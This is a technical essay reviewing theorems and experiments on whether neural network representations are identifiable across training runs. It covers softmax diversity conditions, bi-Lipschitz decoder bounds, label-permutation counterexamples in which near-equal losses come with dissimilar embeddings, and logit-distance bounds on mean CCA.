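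Language models have more than enough labels. The smallest version of GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and 768 dimensions. A ten-class image classifier with a 64-dimensional last layer fails the condition because its label differences span at most nine dimensions. In the published version of their paper, Roeder and colleagues accept that the condition may be restrictive for classifiers with few classes, and call the theorem's application to supervised learning "an interesting curiosity".

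If we remove the horse from the example, the remaining vectors in the first run are (1, 1) for cat and (2, 1) for dog. The second coordinate of f(x) then adds the same amount to both logits and has no effect on the probabilities. That coordinate could record the time of day in one run, the square of the first coordinate in another, and noise in a third, and all three runs would have the same loss. In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) show that, in general, without diversity, an invertible linear map still relates the parts of the embeddings that affect the probabilities, even if the models have different dimensions, but the remaining parts can differ in any way. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) has a similar theorem for classifiers, which guarantees a linear relation to the hidden variables only for the part relevant to classification.

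Having enough labels doesn't guarantee diversity. Roeder and colleagues consider the diversity condition mild because random initial weights have probability zero of producing linearly dependent differences between label vectors. But the condition has to hold at the end of training, after the data have shaped those vectors.

Work by Marconato and colleagues implies a stronger obstacle. They define a model's effective complexity as, roughly, the number of dimensions through which its embeddings and unembeddings interact, and prove that all models with the same probabilities have the same effective complexity. Under the diversity condition, it equals D. So if 500 dimensions are enough to reproduce the true probabilities exactly, no perfectly trained 768-dimensional model satisfies the condition, however large its vocabulary. The other 268 dimensions allow arbitrary differences between runs.

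The theorem still holds when L′ is invertible but nearly singular, but inverting L′ then greatly magnifies any small discrepancy between the two runs' probabilities. Roeder and colleagues suggest choosing different label pairs, which helps only if better-conditioned pairs exist.

### From equal probabilities to perfect training

The theorem assumes that two runs give equal probabilities, whereas identifiability in the limit concerns two runs that minimise the expected loss. To apply it, we therefore need to show that all minimisers give the same probabilities.

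If the model can represent the true distribution, every minimiser of the expected cross-entropy loss predicts the true probabilities. This is because the loss equals the average KL divergence from the true probabilities to the predicted ones, plus a constant that depends only on the data, and the KL divergence is zero only when the two agree.

Marconato and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that language models can represent the true distribution. The first is that D is fixed and may be too small. The second is that a softmax gives every continuation a positive probability, although some sequences presumably never occur in the data. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) makes the first limit exact by proving that D must be at least 2k for a softmax model to be able to divide its probability equally among any k tokens of the vocabulary. Even then, the model can only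 approach these distributions as its logits grow without bound.

Proposition A.1 of Nelson and colleagues is meant to cover models that cannot represent the truth. Instead of assuming a correct model, it assumes that for almost every input, one predicted distribution is closer to the truth in KL divergence than any other, and that some parameter setting produces all these predictions at once. Every minimiser then gives the same probabilities, so under the diversity condition the model is identifiable in the limit up to linear maps, with ε = 0. This resembles their linear regression on curved data.

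However, the uniqueness assumption may fail when the label vectors are learned along with f(x), as they normally are. Nelson and colleagues define the closest prediction for fixed label vectors. If those vectors are diverse, the KL divergence is strictly convex in f(x), so there is at most one best f(x). But two different sets of label vectors may be equally good and still give different probabilities.

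For example, suppose there are three equally common inputs and three labels, and each input has its own label with probability 0.8 and each of the other two with probability 0.1. With D = 2, a softmax model can reproduce these probabilities exactly. With D = 1, the labels must lie on a line. The best arrangement puts two of them at opposite ends and the third halfway between, for an expected loss of about 0.82, compared with 0.64 for a perfect fit. The three labels are interchangeable in the data, so any of them can go in the middle.

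If one run gives the labels the positions 1, −1 and 0, its best embeddings for the three inputs are 1.34, −1.34 and 0. Another run might use the positions 1, 0 and −1, with embeddings 1.34, 0 and −1.34. Both runs minimise the loss, and there are more labels than dimensions, yet no single scaling factor turns one run's embeddings into the other's. The proposition holds if the label vectors are fixed or the model can represent the true distribution. Otherwise it needs the assumption that there are no such ties between minimisers. Exact ties are presumably rare in real data, but I know of no general argument that excludes them.

 

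### The experiments of 2020

Roeder and colleagues also checked how close real training comes to the theorem's prediction, using mean canonical correlation (mean CCA). This measure finds a weighted sum of each run's coordinates so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible, then finds further pairs of sums uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. The result is 1 if the two representations are linear transformations of each other and 0 if they are uncorrelated.

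Their first experiment met the theorem's assumptions by design. The inputs were points in a plane, divided by angle into 18 classes, and the representation had two dimensions. The researchers first fitted a network to these classes, then used that network to generate the labels for the experiment, so the model class was certain to contain the true model. They trained two new networks from random starting points, and the mean CCA reached its maximum after about 4,000 training steps.

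The second experiment applied CPC to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Given a patch from the top half of an image, the network had to pick out the matching patch from the bottom half. The representations had 64 dimensions. Mean CCA rose during training and was higher with more training data. It also increased with network size, which the researchers varied from 64 to 8,192 hidden units. They repeated the data and size comparisons with five pairs of networks.

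For the third, they ran about 2,000 sentences through each of the four published sizes of GPT-2 and compared the models' representations at the last layer and three earlier layers. They reduced each representation to between 16 and 768 principal components, the directions of greatest variance, before computing the correlations, because noisy minor dimensions can produce spuriously high correlations. The mean correlation between last layers approached 1 and was higher than between earlier layers.

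The GPT-2 result fits the theorem but tests it only loosely, because every comparison was between models of different width and depth, whereas the theorem compares models with the same D. Earlier layers might also agree less just because models of different depths have no obviously corresponding layers. The CIFAR-10 experiment is better evidence for the trend because each pair of networks shared an architecture.

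### An autoencoder with an unrestricted decoder

The softmax theorem holds because the model uses f(x) only in an inner product with the label vectors, so changing those vectors can compensate only for a linear change in f. A flexible nonlinear network applied to the representation could compensate for a much wider range of changes.

Consider an autoencoder with encoder f and decoder d, which reconstructs x as d(f(x)), and let both be arbitrary smooth functions. Take any smooth map φ of the latent space that has a smooth inverse. Replace the encoder with φ∘f and the decoder with d∘φ⁻¹. The new reconstruction is

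d(φ⁻¹(φ(f(x)))) = d(f(x)),

which is the same as before for every input. If the original autoencoder was a minimiser, so is the warped one.

With two latents, for example, let φ(z₁, z₂) = (z₁, z₂ + c·z₁²), where c is any number. The new decoder undoes the warp by subtracting c·z₁² from the second latent. Suppose three inputs have the latents (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 0), which lie on a line. With c = 1 they move to (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), which form a V. If z₂ measured how gloomy a sentence was, a researcher could read gloominess from the second coordinate of the first run, but no weighted sum of the second run's coordinates would recover it exactly.

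Any linear map, even with a shift, sends at least one of the three original points to a position c/2 or more away from its warped version. Since c can be as large as we like, no finite error bound ε holds for every pair of minimisers.

Fixing the distribution of the latents isn't enough either. Suppose they follow a standard two-dimensional Gaussian. We can still rotate each point about the origin by an angle equal to its squared length, so that points further out turn further. This leaves the Gaussian unchanged but bends straight lines into spirals, and the decoder can undo it by rotating each point back. Nelson and colleagues cite impossibility results and counterexamples from nonlinear ICA, where the same kind of freedom arises. The linear autoencoder of the previous section avoided this problem only because its decoder was a matrix.

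The same ambiguity affects the hidden layers of softmax models. Let r(x) be the representation at some earlier layer, and let m be the part of the network that maps it to the last-layer representation, so that f(x) = m(r(x)). If the layers on both sides are flexible enough, we can replace r with φ∘r and m with m∘φ⁻¹, where φ is a nonlinear invertible map, without changing the last layer or any of the probabilities. The softmax theorem therefore identifies the last layer of a language model but not the middle layers, where interpretability researchers find many of their features. Identifying the middle layers requires some limit on how much the later layers can stretch or bend the space.

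## When are a network's hidden layers nearly identifiable?

Theorem 1 of Nelson and colleagues bounds how far a given hidden layer can differ between runs, assuming a limit on how much the layers after it stretch or compress space. The encoder f maps an input to a vector at the hidden layer, and the decoder g, which consists of everything after that layer, maps that vector to the output. (Here g is always a decoder, unlike in the previous section, where g(y) was the vector of a label.) The latent space of a run is the set of hidden vectors that the data can produce.

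The theorem makes four assumptions about the minimisers:

- They all compute the same output, so g∘f is the same function in every run.
- The decoder is smooth and injective, meaning that it never maps two different latent vectors to the same output.
- The decoder is locally (1+L)-bi-Lipschitz, so near each latent vector it stretches or shrinks distances by a factor of at most 1+L.
- The latent space is bounded and convex, so it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points.

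Then f is ε-nearly identifiable in the limit up to rigid maps, with

ε = c_D √(2L + L²) Δ,

where Δ is the largest latent diameter of any minimiser and c_D is a constant that depends only on the number of latents D.

The first assumption is often reasonable. With squared error, for instance, only the conditional mean of the target minimises the expected loss, so every minimiser computes it if the network is flexible enough. An autoencoder can satisfy the assumption even if it reconstructs its inputs badly.

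The word "locally" matters because decoders usually map a few latents to many outputs. If we roll a sheet of paper into a tube, lengths measured along the paper stay the same, although opposite edges come close together. Similarly, a decoder can bend the latent space into a complicated surface and still have an L close to zero, as long as it barely stretches or shrinks lengths along the surface. For a smooth decoder, this means that all singular values of the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives that describes the map near a point, must lie between 1/(1+L) and 1+L.

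### The proof

Take two minimisers with encoders f and f′ and decoders g and g′. They have the same output, so g(f(x)) = g′(f′(x)) for every input x. Since g′ is injective, we can undo it:

f′(x) = g′⁻¹(g(f(x))) = T(f(x)), where T = g′⁻¹∘g.

The map T turns the first run's latent vector for any input into the second run's latent vector for the same input. It applies the first run's decoder, then inverts the second run's decoder. Each step changes short lengths by a factor of at most 1+L, so T changes them by a factor of at most (1+L)².

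Convexity extends this from short distances to long ones. The straight line between two latent vectors of the first run stays inside the latent space, so T maps it to a curve that is at most (1+L)² times as long. The distance between the ends of that curve can't exceed its length. The same argument applied to T⁻¹ in the second latent space shows that T can't shrink any distance by more than (1+L)² either. Since no distance exceeds Δ, no distance changes by more than

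((1+L)² − 1)Δ = (2L + L²)Δ.

This intermediate result is enough for a researcher who only wants to know which inputs a network represents as similar. With L = 0.01, the distance between the representations of any two inputs differs between the two runs by at most about 2% of the latent diameter, regardless of the number of latents.

Near-identifiability also requires a single rigid map that brings all the vectors of one run close to those of the other. A near-isometry is a map that changes every distance by at most a fixed amount. Alestalo, Trotsenko and Väisälä (2001) proved in *Isometric approximation* that a near-isometry of a bounded set is close to an isometry, a map that preserves all distances exactly. Applied to T, their theorem gives an isometry U that is within c_D √(2L + L²) Δ of T everywhere. By the Mazur–Ulam theorem, U must be a rotation or reflection combined with a shift.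 So f′ differs from U∘f by at most ε on every input that can occur.

Nelson and colleagues leave out a condition of the approximation theorem. *A survey of nearisometries* (Väisälä, 2001) includes the requirement that distances change by at most one diameter, which here means L ≤ 0.41. The omission does no harm, because for larger L the bound is so weak that it holds trivially.

### How small does L have to be?

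For three latents, Nelson and colleagues give c_3 ≈ 18.8. If L = 0.01, then √(2L + L²) is about 0.142 and the bound is

ε ≈ 18.8 × 0.142 × Δ ≈ 2.7Δ.

An error bound of 2.7 latent diameters rules out nothing, because any two representations of diameter Δ in three dimensions can be shifted to within 1.22Δ of each other on every input, even if they come from unrelated networks. This follows from Jung's theorem, which implies that each representation fits into a ball of radius 0.61Δ, so both can be shifted into the same ball. Theorem 1 improves on 1.22Δ only if L is below about 0.002. To guarantee an error of at most 0.1Δ, L must be about 0.000014, so the decoder may stretch or compress lengths by no more than about one part in 70,000.

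This gets much worse with more latents. The recursive formula that Nelson and colleagues quote for c_D implies a lower bound that more than doubles with each added dimension. c_D is above 3,900 for D = 10, and above 10²⁶⁸ for D = 768, the width of the smallest GPT-2.

These numbers reflect the approximation theorem more than the networks. Progress on that problem has been slow. Fickett proved the first result for bounded sets in 1982, with a bound proportional to the distortion raised to the power 1/2ⁿ in n dimensions (Choi and Jung, 2023, *Hyers-Ulam stability of isometries on bounded domains-II*). In three dimensions the exponent is 1/8, so reducing the bound tenfold requires reducing the distortion by a factor of 100 million. The square root in the theorem of Alestalo and colleagues lowers that factor to 100.

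A tighter bound holds for the latent spaces in Theorem 1. The square root is unavoidable in general because some sets are thin. In Väisälä's example, a map bends the line segment from −1 to 1 into a shallow V in the plane. If both ends rise by 0.1, no distance along the segment changes by more than 0.01, yet every straight copy of the segment misses the V by at least 0.05 somewhere. A thick bar can't bend like this because one side would have to stretch and the other shrink. Väisälä reports a bound proportional to the distortion itself for every bounded set of positive thickness, where thickness is the width of the narrowest slab that contains the set. Any convex set with an interior has positive thickness.

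So the square root in Theorem 1 is unnecessary, at least for small L. The price is a constant that depends on the shape of the latent space as well as on D. For a ball, the survey gives the constant explicitly as 10D^(3/2), which leads to

ε = 10 D^(3/2) (2L + L²) Δ.

The table shows how small L must be for each formula to guarantee an error of at most 0.1Δ.

| Number of latents D | L needed by Theorem 1 | L needed by the linear bound for a ball |
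|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.000014 | 0.00096 |
| 10 | below 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.00016 |
| 768 | below 10⁻⁵³⁹ | 0.0000002 |

The linear bound is an enormous improvement, but its requirements are still severe, and a ball is a favourable case. A representation that varies widely in some directions and hardly at all in others is thin relative to its diameter, so the constant may be larger.

Real pairs of runs may be much closer together than these bounds allow. In one example, two latents fill a disc of radius 1. One decoder turns each point about the centre by an angle of 0.02 ln r, where r is the point's distance from the centre, and another decoder turns it by the same angle in the opposite direction. Each stretches lengths by about 1% at most. (The maps need a little smoothing at the centre.) The stitching map then turns points by 0.04 ln r. The best rigid map rotates all points by a single intermediate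 angle and leaves an error of about 0.6% of the diameter. The linear bound for this case is 57% of the diameter. The true worst case for a disc with L = 0.01 lies between these figures, and I would guess much nearer the lower one.

The dependence on dimension is at least partly real. Väisälä describes a construction by Matoušková that groups the coordinates into pairs and turns each pair by an angle that depends on the pair's size. A vector concentrated in one pair turns by 90 degrees, while a vector spread evenly over very many pairs hardly turns at all. No single rotation can match both, so any rotation is off by at least 0.71 somewhere on the unit ball, however little the map stretches lengths. Therefore no constant works for all dimensions. But the construction needs more dimensions as the stretching gets smaller, and stretching of 1% takes about 10¹³⁷ dimensions. In 512 dimensions, it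 needs stretching of about 57%. This leaves open whether a 768-dimensional layer with a small L could differ much between runs.

### Gaps and curves in the latent space

The proof uses convexity to get from short distances to long ones, and the conclusion can fail completely without it. Suppose the latent space consists of two separate discs, one for pictures of cats and one for cars. In a second run, the car disc could be rotated by 90 degrees and the cat disc unchanged. Each decoder can be a perfect local isometry, so L = 0, but no single rigid map aligns the two runs. Such gaps are likely in classifiers because they are trained to separate their inputs into groups.

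Near-identifiability can also fail when the latent space is connected. Take a straight strip of length 3.14 and width 0.02, and bend it into a half-ring with radii between 0.99 and 1.01. Lengths change by at most about 1% locally, but the distance between the ends falls from 3.14 to 2. Theorem 1 excludes this pair because the half-ring isn't convex. For the same reason, it would exclude many natural representations, such as one that arranges colours or days of the week in a circle.

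Taken literally, the convexity assumption never holds for a language model. There are finitely many texts of a given maximum length, so the latent space is a finite set of points, which is convex only if it has a single point. The points might be dense enough to behave like a convex set, but this would need to be checked.

The proof would not need convexity if the decoders preserved all distances, not only short ones, to within a factor of 1+L. T would then preserve distances to within (1+L)², and the rest of the proof would go through because the approximation theorem applies to any bounded set, including a finite one. However, the decoder may then no longer bend the latent space much, which was the advantage of a local condition.

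### Decoders that discard information

If g is injective, meaning that it never maps two different latent vectors to the same output, then two inputs with the same output must have the same latent vector. So the hidden layer can't contain any information that the output lacks.

Classifiers usually violate this condition. A middle layer might encode the lighting in a photograph, which helps the next few layers recognise an object, and later layers might then discard it because the label doesn't depend on it. Lighting would then be part of f(x) but absent from the output. The theorem doesn't apply to such a layer, and different runs are free to represent the discarded information differently. Strong compression is almost as serious a problem. If the later layers shrink the direction for lighting to a tenth of its size without removing it, then 1+L is at least 10, which is far too large for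 the theorem to guarantee anything.

Architecture can also rule out injectivity. If the latent space has full dimension, a smooth map from a wider layer to a narrower one has to send some different points to the same output. A transformer avoids this problem because its residual layers all have the same width. However, GPT-2 normalises its final vector before it computes the logits. Doubling the vector before normalisation leaves the result practically unchanged, so a decoder that includes this step isn't injective.

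In one case, a small L already implies injectivity. *Injectivity of quasi-isometric mappings of balls* (Gevirtz, 1982) proves that a map that is invertible near every point of a ball is injective on the whole ball if the ratio between its largest and smallest local stretching is below about 1.114. For a decoder between layers of equal width, this corresponds to L below about 0.055. Anyone who established the very small L that Theorem 1 needs would therefore not have to verify injectivity separately, provided that the latent space is a ball and the decoder collapses no direction.

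### Do regularisers make decoders nearly isometric?

Nelson and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that the bi-Lipschitz assumption is hard to test. They argue for it indirectly from dynamical isometry, a condition in which the singular values of a network's Jacobian concentrate near 1. Networks with this property are easier to train because signals neither explode nor vanish as they pass through many layers. They cite earlier work that links the property to weight decay, residual connections, normalisation techniques in image generators and special ways of choosing the initial weights.

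Nelson and colleagues show that if every singular value is within δ of 1, (1+δ)/(1−δ) can serve as the bi-Lipschitz constant. The smaller value 1/(1−δ) is enough. Neither works if the output has fewer dimensions than the latent space, because some directions then collapse however close to 1 the remaining singular values are. If all singular values lie between 0.9 and 1.1, which would be remarkably uniform for a deep nonlinear network, then L is about 0.11, and with three latents Theorem 1 allows an error of 9 diameters.

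So the argument from regularisers supports a tendency, but it falls far short of the accuracy that the theorem requires. A special initialisation also affects where training starts, while the theorem is about the minimisers. A penalty on large decoder weights discourages stretching, but the theorem also requires a limit on shrinking. Autoencoders with weight decay can get that limit from the penalty on the encoder, as in the linear example. The condition also has to hold at every latent vector, so it isn't enough for most singular values to be near 1. A related theorem by Buchholz and Schölkopf requires near-isometry only on average, so it bounds only the average error.

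The weaker conclusion about distances remains much more informative. With L = 0.11, the distance between two inputs still differs between any two runs by at most about 23% of the diameter, regardless of D.

Regularisers don't have to fix the overall scale. If every run's decoder doubles all lengths, the doubling cancels in T, which applies one decoder and then the inverse of the other. Only differences in stretching between directions, places or runs contribute to L.

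### Masked autoencoders

A masked autoencoder receives an image with some parts hidden and has to reconstruct the whole. Its loss is the squared error, so the best output for a masked image is the average of the complete images it could have come from, weighted by their probability. This average is unique for almost every masked image. Nelson and colleagues use this to show that all minimisers have the same output, although none can reconstruct the hidden parts exactly.

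The training loss constrains the encoder only on masked images, but after training, researchers normally give it complete ones. The proof therefore assumes that the network is continuous and that every complete image is a limit of masked ones, so the output for a complete image must be the limit of the outputs for those masked images. The second assumption is reasonable if the masks are sometimes very small. But a masked autoencoder that always hides three quarters of the image never receives anything close to a complete one, so the assumption fails and the theorem covers only the representations of masked images.

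Masked autoencoders suit the theorem better than classifiers do. They output an image, so they are less likely to discard information about the input, and their decoders map into a high-dimensional space, where a surface can bend without stretching.

### The step to language models

For classifiers and language models, Nelson and colleagues take the last layer before the unembedding as the output of g. They then combine Theorem 1 with the earlier result that this layer is identifiable up to an invertible linear map. But Theorem 1 assumes that the output is exactly the same in every run. If the last layers of two runs are related by a matrix A, then g′(f′(x)) = A g(f(x)), and the stitching map becomes

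T = g′⁻¹∘A∘g.

A also distorts lengths. If its singular values lie between a and b, then T can change short lengths by factors from a/(1+L)² to b(1+L)². In the previous section's example with cat, dog and horse, the singular values of A are about 0.44 and 1.14. Even if both decoders were perfect isometries, T would shrink lengths in one direction by more than half, which no rigid map can undo. The proof as given therefore doesn't establish near-identifiability up to rigid maps for language models unless A is close to a rotation or reflection.

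One fix is to use the centred logits as the output, because they are exactly identifiable. We get them by subtracting the average logit over all tokens from each logit. The probabilities determine the centred logits, so all minimisers with the same probabilities have the same centred logits. Let W be the matrix whose rows are the tokens' unembeddings, each minus the average unembedding. The centred logits are then W g(f(x)). The first assumption now holds, but the decoder is W∘g, so its distortion also depends on the singular values of W.

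In the same example, W has singular values of 1 and 0.58 in the first run, and 1.41 and 0.82 in the second. Across both runs, the largest is about 2.4 times the smallest. A scale common to all four values would cancel, but this ratio doesn't, and it replaces (1+L)² in the bound even if g is a perfect isometry. For an error of at most 0.1Δ in three dimensions, the ratio would have to be below 1.00003. Nothing in language model training obviously makes the unembedding this uniform. Some directions of W are probably much stronger than others, because tokens differ greatly in frequency and meaning.

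Another fix is to allow the hidden layers of two runs to differ by any linear map plus a shift, instead of only a rigid map. If f maps to a layer as wide as the last one, its decoder g maps a D-dimensional space to a D-dimensional space, so it cannot bend without stretching. Fritz John studied such maps in 1961, as Väisälä recounts, and on a ball a locally (1+L)-bi-Lipschitz map with small L must be close to a rigid map. The hidden layer is therefore nearly a rotated or reflected copy of the last layer. If g is within η of a rigid map in both runs, then f′ is within (1 + ‖A‖)η of a linear map of f plus a shift, where ‖A‖ is the largest singular value of A. A language model's hidden layer would then be nearly identifiable up to linear maps and shifts, which is enough to transfer a linear feature detector approximately.

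But this argument also points to a problem with applying the theorem to transformers. If L is small, the layers between the hidden layer and the last one do little more than rotate the representation. Interpretability researchers study the middle layers because later layers compute something new from them, and that computation presumably stretches some directions and compresses others. Where that happens, L is large and the theorem guarantees little. An autoencoder's decoder, by contrast, can turn two latents into a strongly curved surface in a space of several hundred pixels and still have L = 0.

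### An experiment with handwritten digits

Nelson and colleagues used MNIST, a dataset of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, to test the predicted relation between L and how much runs disagree. They trained pairs of autoencoders with two latents and no bias terms. All the weight matrices were orthogonal, so the only source of distortion was the activation function, a LeakyReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a leak α between 0 and 1.

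With α = 1 the function does nothing, and the whole network is linear and its decoder isometric. With α = 0 it is an ordinary ReLU, which can erase information. In between, the paper gives 1/α³ as an upper limit on the decoder's bi-Lipschitz constant, one factor for each of three layers. This is 1.37 for α = 0.9, 8 for α = 0.5 and 64 for α = 0.25. (Two captions in the paper have the direction reversed and associate α = 1 with large distortion or α = 0 with small distortion.)

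The researchers used six values of α (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 1) with ten seeds each, for a total of 60 pairs. They excluded the 11 pairs in which at least one autoencoder reconstructed the images poorly, judged by a cut-off based on the runs with α = 0.9. For the rest, they estimated L from the decoder's Jacobian at 1,000 latent vectors, in ten random directions each. They also measured the average distance between the two representations in each pair after the best rigid alignment.

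The error fell as L fell, and approached zero for the nearly isometric networks. The results were similar whether the researchers used the average or the maximum distortion over the sample. They also trained separate autoencoders for each digit, to check whether gaps between classes caused the disagreement. They excluded five of these 180 pairs and found the same pattern in the rest.

The result supports the mechanism behind the theorem, that limiting distortion makes runs agree, but it is much weaker evidence for the formula. Even at α = 0.9, where the bi-Lipschitz constant is guaranteed to be at most 1.37, the bound is several latent diameters, so almost any outcome would have satisfied it. The curve fitted to the results was proportional to √(L + L²), with a free slope and a free offset, so the fit can't confirm the formula's constant and probably can't distinguish a square root from a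 straight line over a limited range. At α = 1 the networks are linear autoencoders with orthonormal decoders, and elementary algebra already predicts that runs will agree up to rotation and reflection.

Changing α affects the reconstructions as well as L. They got worse as the networks became more isometric, as expected for networks closer to linear. A cut-off on reconstruction error therefore probably removed mostly pairs from the more isometric end of the range, where the theorem makes its sharpest prediction. More strongly nonlinear networks may also settle in different local minima and produce different reconstructions. Such pairs violate the theorem's first assumption, so their latents could disagree even if their decoders had the same L as the others. Comparing each pair's outputs as well as their latents would distinguish this explanation from the effect of L.

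## Do almost equally good models have almost the same representations?

The theorems of the last two sections compare perfectly trained runs. Real runs stop a little above the minimum loss, so their outputs differ a little. For softmax models, a small difference in outputs, as measured by KL divergence, doesn't guarantee a small difference in representations. Nielsen and colleagues proved that the KL divergence between two models can be as close to zero as we like even though no linear map turns the last-layer embeddings of one into those of the other.

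### Two runs that exchange two labels

Consider an image classifier with two-dimensional embeddings and four labels. All the unembeddings have length ρ, and each picture's embedding has length 1 and points in the same direction as the unembedding of its label. In a second run, ship and truck have changed places:

| Label | Embedding in the first run | Embedding in the second run |
|---|---|---|
| horse | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
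| frog | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| ship | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| truck | (0, −1) | (−1, 0) |

For a picture of a horse, the first run's logits are ρ for horse, 0 for frog and truck, and −ρ for ship. The second run swaps the logits for truck and ship. Both runs give horse the same probability and differ only in which wrong label is least likely. The same is true for pictures of frogs, trucks and ships. The KL divergence between the runs is 0.13 for ρ = 3 but only 0.0005 for ρ = 10, because every wrong label then has a probability below 0.00005 and swapping two of them barely changes the distribution.

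The embeddings don't depend on ρ, so they differ just as much at ρ = 10 as at ρ = 3. In the first run, the first coordinate minus the second is 1 for things found on land (horse and truck) and −1 for things found in water (frog and ship). In the second run, horse and truck lie on opposite sides of the origin, and so do frog and ship, so no linear classifier can separate land from water. The sum of the coordinates separates animals from vehicles in both runs. The mean CCA is therefore 0.5, the average of correlations of 1 and 0.

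The theorem of Nielsen and colleagues generalises this trick to any number of dimensions D ≥ 2 and any number of labels that is at least D + 1. All unembeddings have length ρ, and each embedding makes a smaller angle with one unembedding than with any other. The second model permutes some of the unembeddings and moves each cluster of embeddings along with its label. As ρ grows, the probability of the same label approaches 1 in both models for every input, so the KL divergence goes to zero while the embeddings do not change. In their proof, inputs from two neighbouring classes come arbitrarily close together at the boundary, and the permutation then separates the two classes. No continuous map, and therefore no linear map, can convert one set of embeddings into the other. The models satisfy the diversity condition, so the exact theorem would apply to them if their probabilities were equal.

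Nielsen and colleagues also built such pairs numerically. They spaced the unembeddings evenly around a circle, permuted them for the second model, and increased ρ:

| Length ρ | KL divergence | Mean CCA |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 6 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 12 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 |
| 15 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The KL divergence falls by almost four orders of magnitude, and at no point is there any linear relation worth mentioning between the embeddings.

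The same construction proves the earlier result about classifiers with nearly zero loss, and the two classifiers can have equal losses. In the four-label example, both runs have a loss of 0.00009 at ρ = 10. When each input has one certain label, the loss has no minimiser, so runs never reach the point where the exact theorem would apply, and getting closer to zero loss does not make their embeddings more alike.

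### Properties that hold only at exact equality

Reizinger and colleagues had already described this kind of failure in 2024 as ε-non-identifiability, meaning that a model within a KL divergence of ε of another can lack a property the other has. Their example was in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Suppose such prompts make up one in a million of the contexts in the training distribution, and a second model's predictions on them differ from the first's by a KL divergence of 10, which is enormous. If the two models agree everywhere else, the average KL divergence is only 0.00001, so their losses would be almost the same even though the second model lacks the ability.

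In these terms, a linear relation between embeddings is ε-non-identifiable for every positive ε, though for a slightly different reason than in the in-context example, which relies on rare inputs. The label exchange moves every picture of a ship or a truck to a new place, however common such pictures are. The resulting disagreement has little effect on the loss because it concerns improbable labels, so testing on more typical inputs would not expose it.

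A similar problem can make an exact theorem useless if it covers only a restricted class of functions. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz, Rajendran et al., 2023) studies how to recover hidden Gaussian variables from data that an unknown function produces from them. Earlier work assumed that this function was linear or polynomial, but this paper allows any differentiable function that gives different outputs for different hidden values. One reason for this generality is a lemma about approximation. Identifiability within a restricted class can be worthless if functions in that class can come arbitrarily close to those in a larger, non-identifiable class.

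The twist from our discussion of autoencoders, which bends straight lines into spirals but leaves a Gaussian unchanged, illustrates the lemma. With Gaussian latents, a decoder d and a second decoder that applies this twist before d generate exactly the same data distribution. Polynomials can approximate both decoders as closely as we like on any bounded region. The two polynomials then generate almost the same distribution, but their latents still differ by almost the whole twist. Even a true theorem that polynomial decoders with exactly the same data distribution have linearly related latents would not exclude this pair, because their distributions differ slightly, though by too little for any realistic sample to detect.

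### Ten classifiers trained on CIFAR-10

The pairs in the theorem are constructions, so we also need to know whether training ever produces similar pairs. Nielsen and colleagues trained ten classifiers on CIFAR-10, using a standard image network with a two-dimensional last layer. The representations of the images in each class formed a cluster, and the order of the clusters around the origin depended on the random seed. Trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one run, and between automobiles and horses in another.

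These two runs had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, and the mean CCA between their embeddings was 0.55, so almost equally good classifiers can have quite different embeddings. But the pair is weak evidence for the phenomenon in the theorem, because its KL divergence was about 1.1 in either direction, more than ten thousand times the smallest value in the table above. When we draw a label from one run's predictions, the other run typically gives that label roughly a third of the probability that the first run did. It is no surprise that models with such different predictions had different embeddings. Their losses were also far from zero, compared with a loss of 2.30 for guessing all ten labels with equal probability.

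Permutations are probably unusually easy to find in two dimensions. On a circle, each cluster has only two neighbours, and exchanging two clusters changes the neighbours of several others. In nine dimensions, ten clusters can all be equally far from one another, so exchanging two of them is a reflection, which a linear map can undo. Language models lack this symmetry, because 50,000 tokens cannot all be equally far apart in 768 dimensions. Still, we can't tell from the result for two-dimensional classifiers how often large models end up in different arrangements.

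### Measuring the difference in logits

KL divergence multiplies each disagreement by the label's probability, so improbable labels barely affect it. A measure that gives them full weight can do better, and Nielsen and colleagues first proposed the log-likelihood variance distance. For each label, they take the log-probabilities that the two models give it across all inputs, rescale them to a comparable spread, and compute the standard deviation of their difference. They do the same for each input across all labels. The distance is essentially the largest of these standard deviations, plus a small correction that ensures it is zero only for equal distributions. For the constructed pairs in the table, it stays at about 1.32 while the KL divergence goes to zero.

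If this distance is at most ε, then a measure of dissimilarity between the two representations is at most 2Dε. The measure is zero when the log-ratios of the two models match after rescaling and rotation, which implies a linear relation between the embeddings. It never exceeds 1, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2D), which is 0.25 for two dimensions and about 0.00065 for 768. The CIFAR-10 pair had a distance of about 1.55, and no two classifiers trained on those photographs were close enough for the bound to be informative. Nielsen and colleagues consider the bound far from tight, because the dissimilarity they measured grew more slowly than the bound did.

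The same four researchers and Simon Buchholz then analysed a simpler measure in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*. For each input, they centre each model's logits and take the Euclidean distance between the two lists. The logit distance is the root mean square of these distances over all inputs. In the four-label example, it equals ρ√2, so it grows from 4.2 at ρ = 3 to 14.1 at ρ = 10 while the KL divergence shrinks.

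The five researchers proved that a small logit distance guarantees a high mean CCA:

mean CCA ≥ 1 − d² / (Dμ).

Here d is the logit distance. The logits of a model with D-dimensional embeddings can vary in only D directions, however many labels there are, and μ is their variance in the direction where they vary least. If the logits vary equally in all D directions, the fraction is the squared logit distance divided by the total variance of the logits. In that case, two models whose squared logit distance is 1% of the total variance have a mean CCA of at least 0.99. In the four-label example, d² is 2ρ² and μ is ρ², so the bound is zero for every ρ, which is consistent with the actual value of 0.5.

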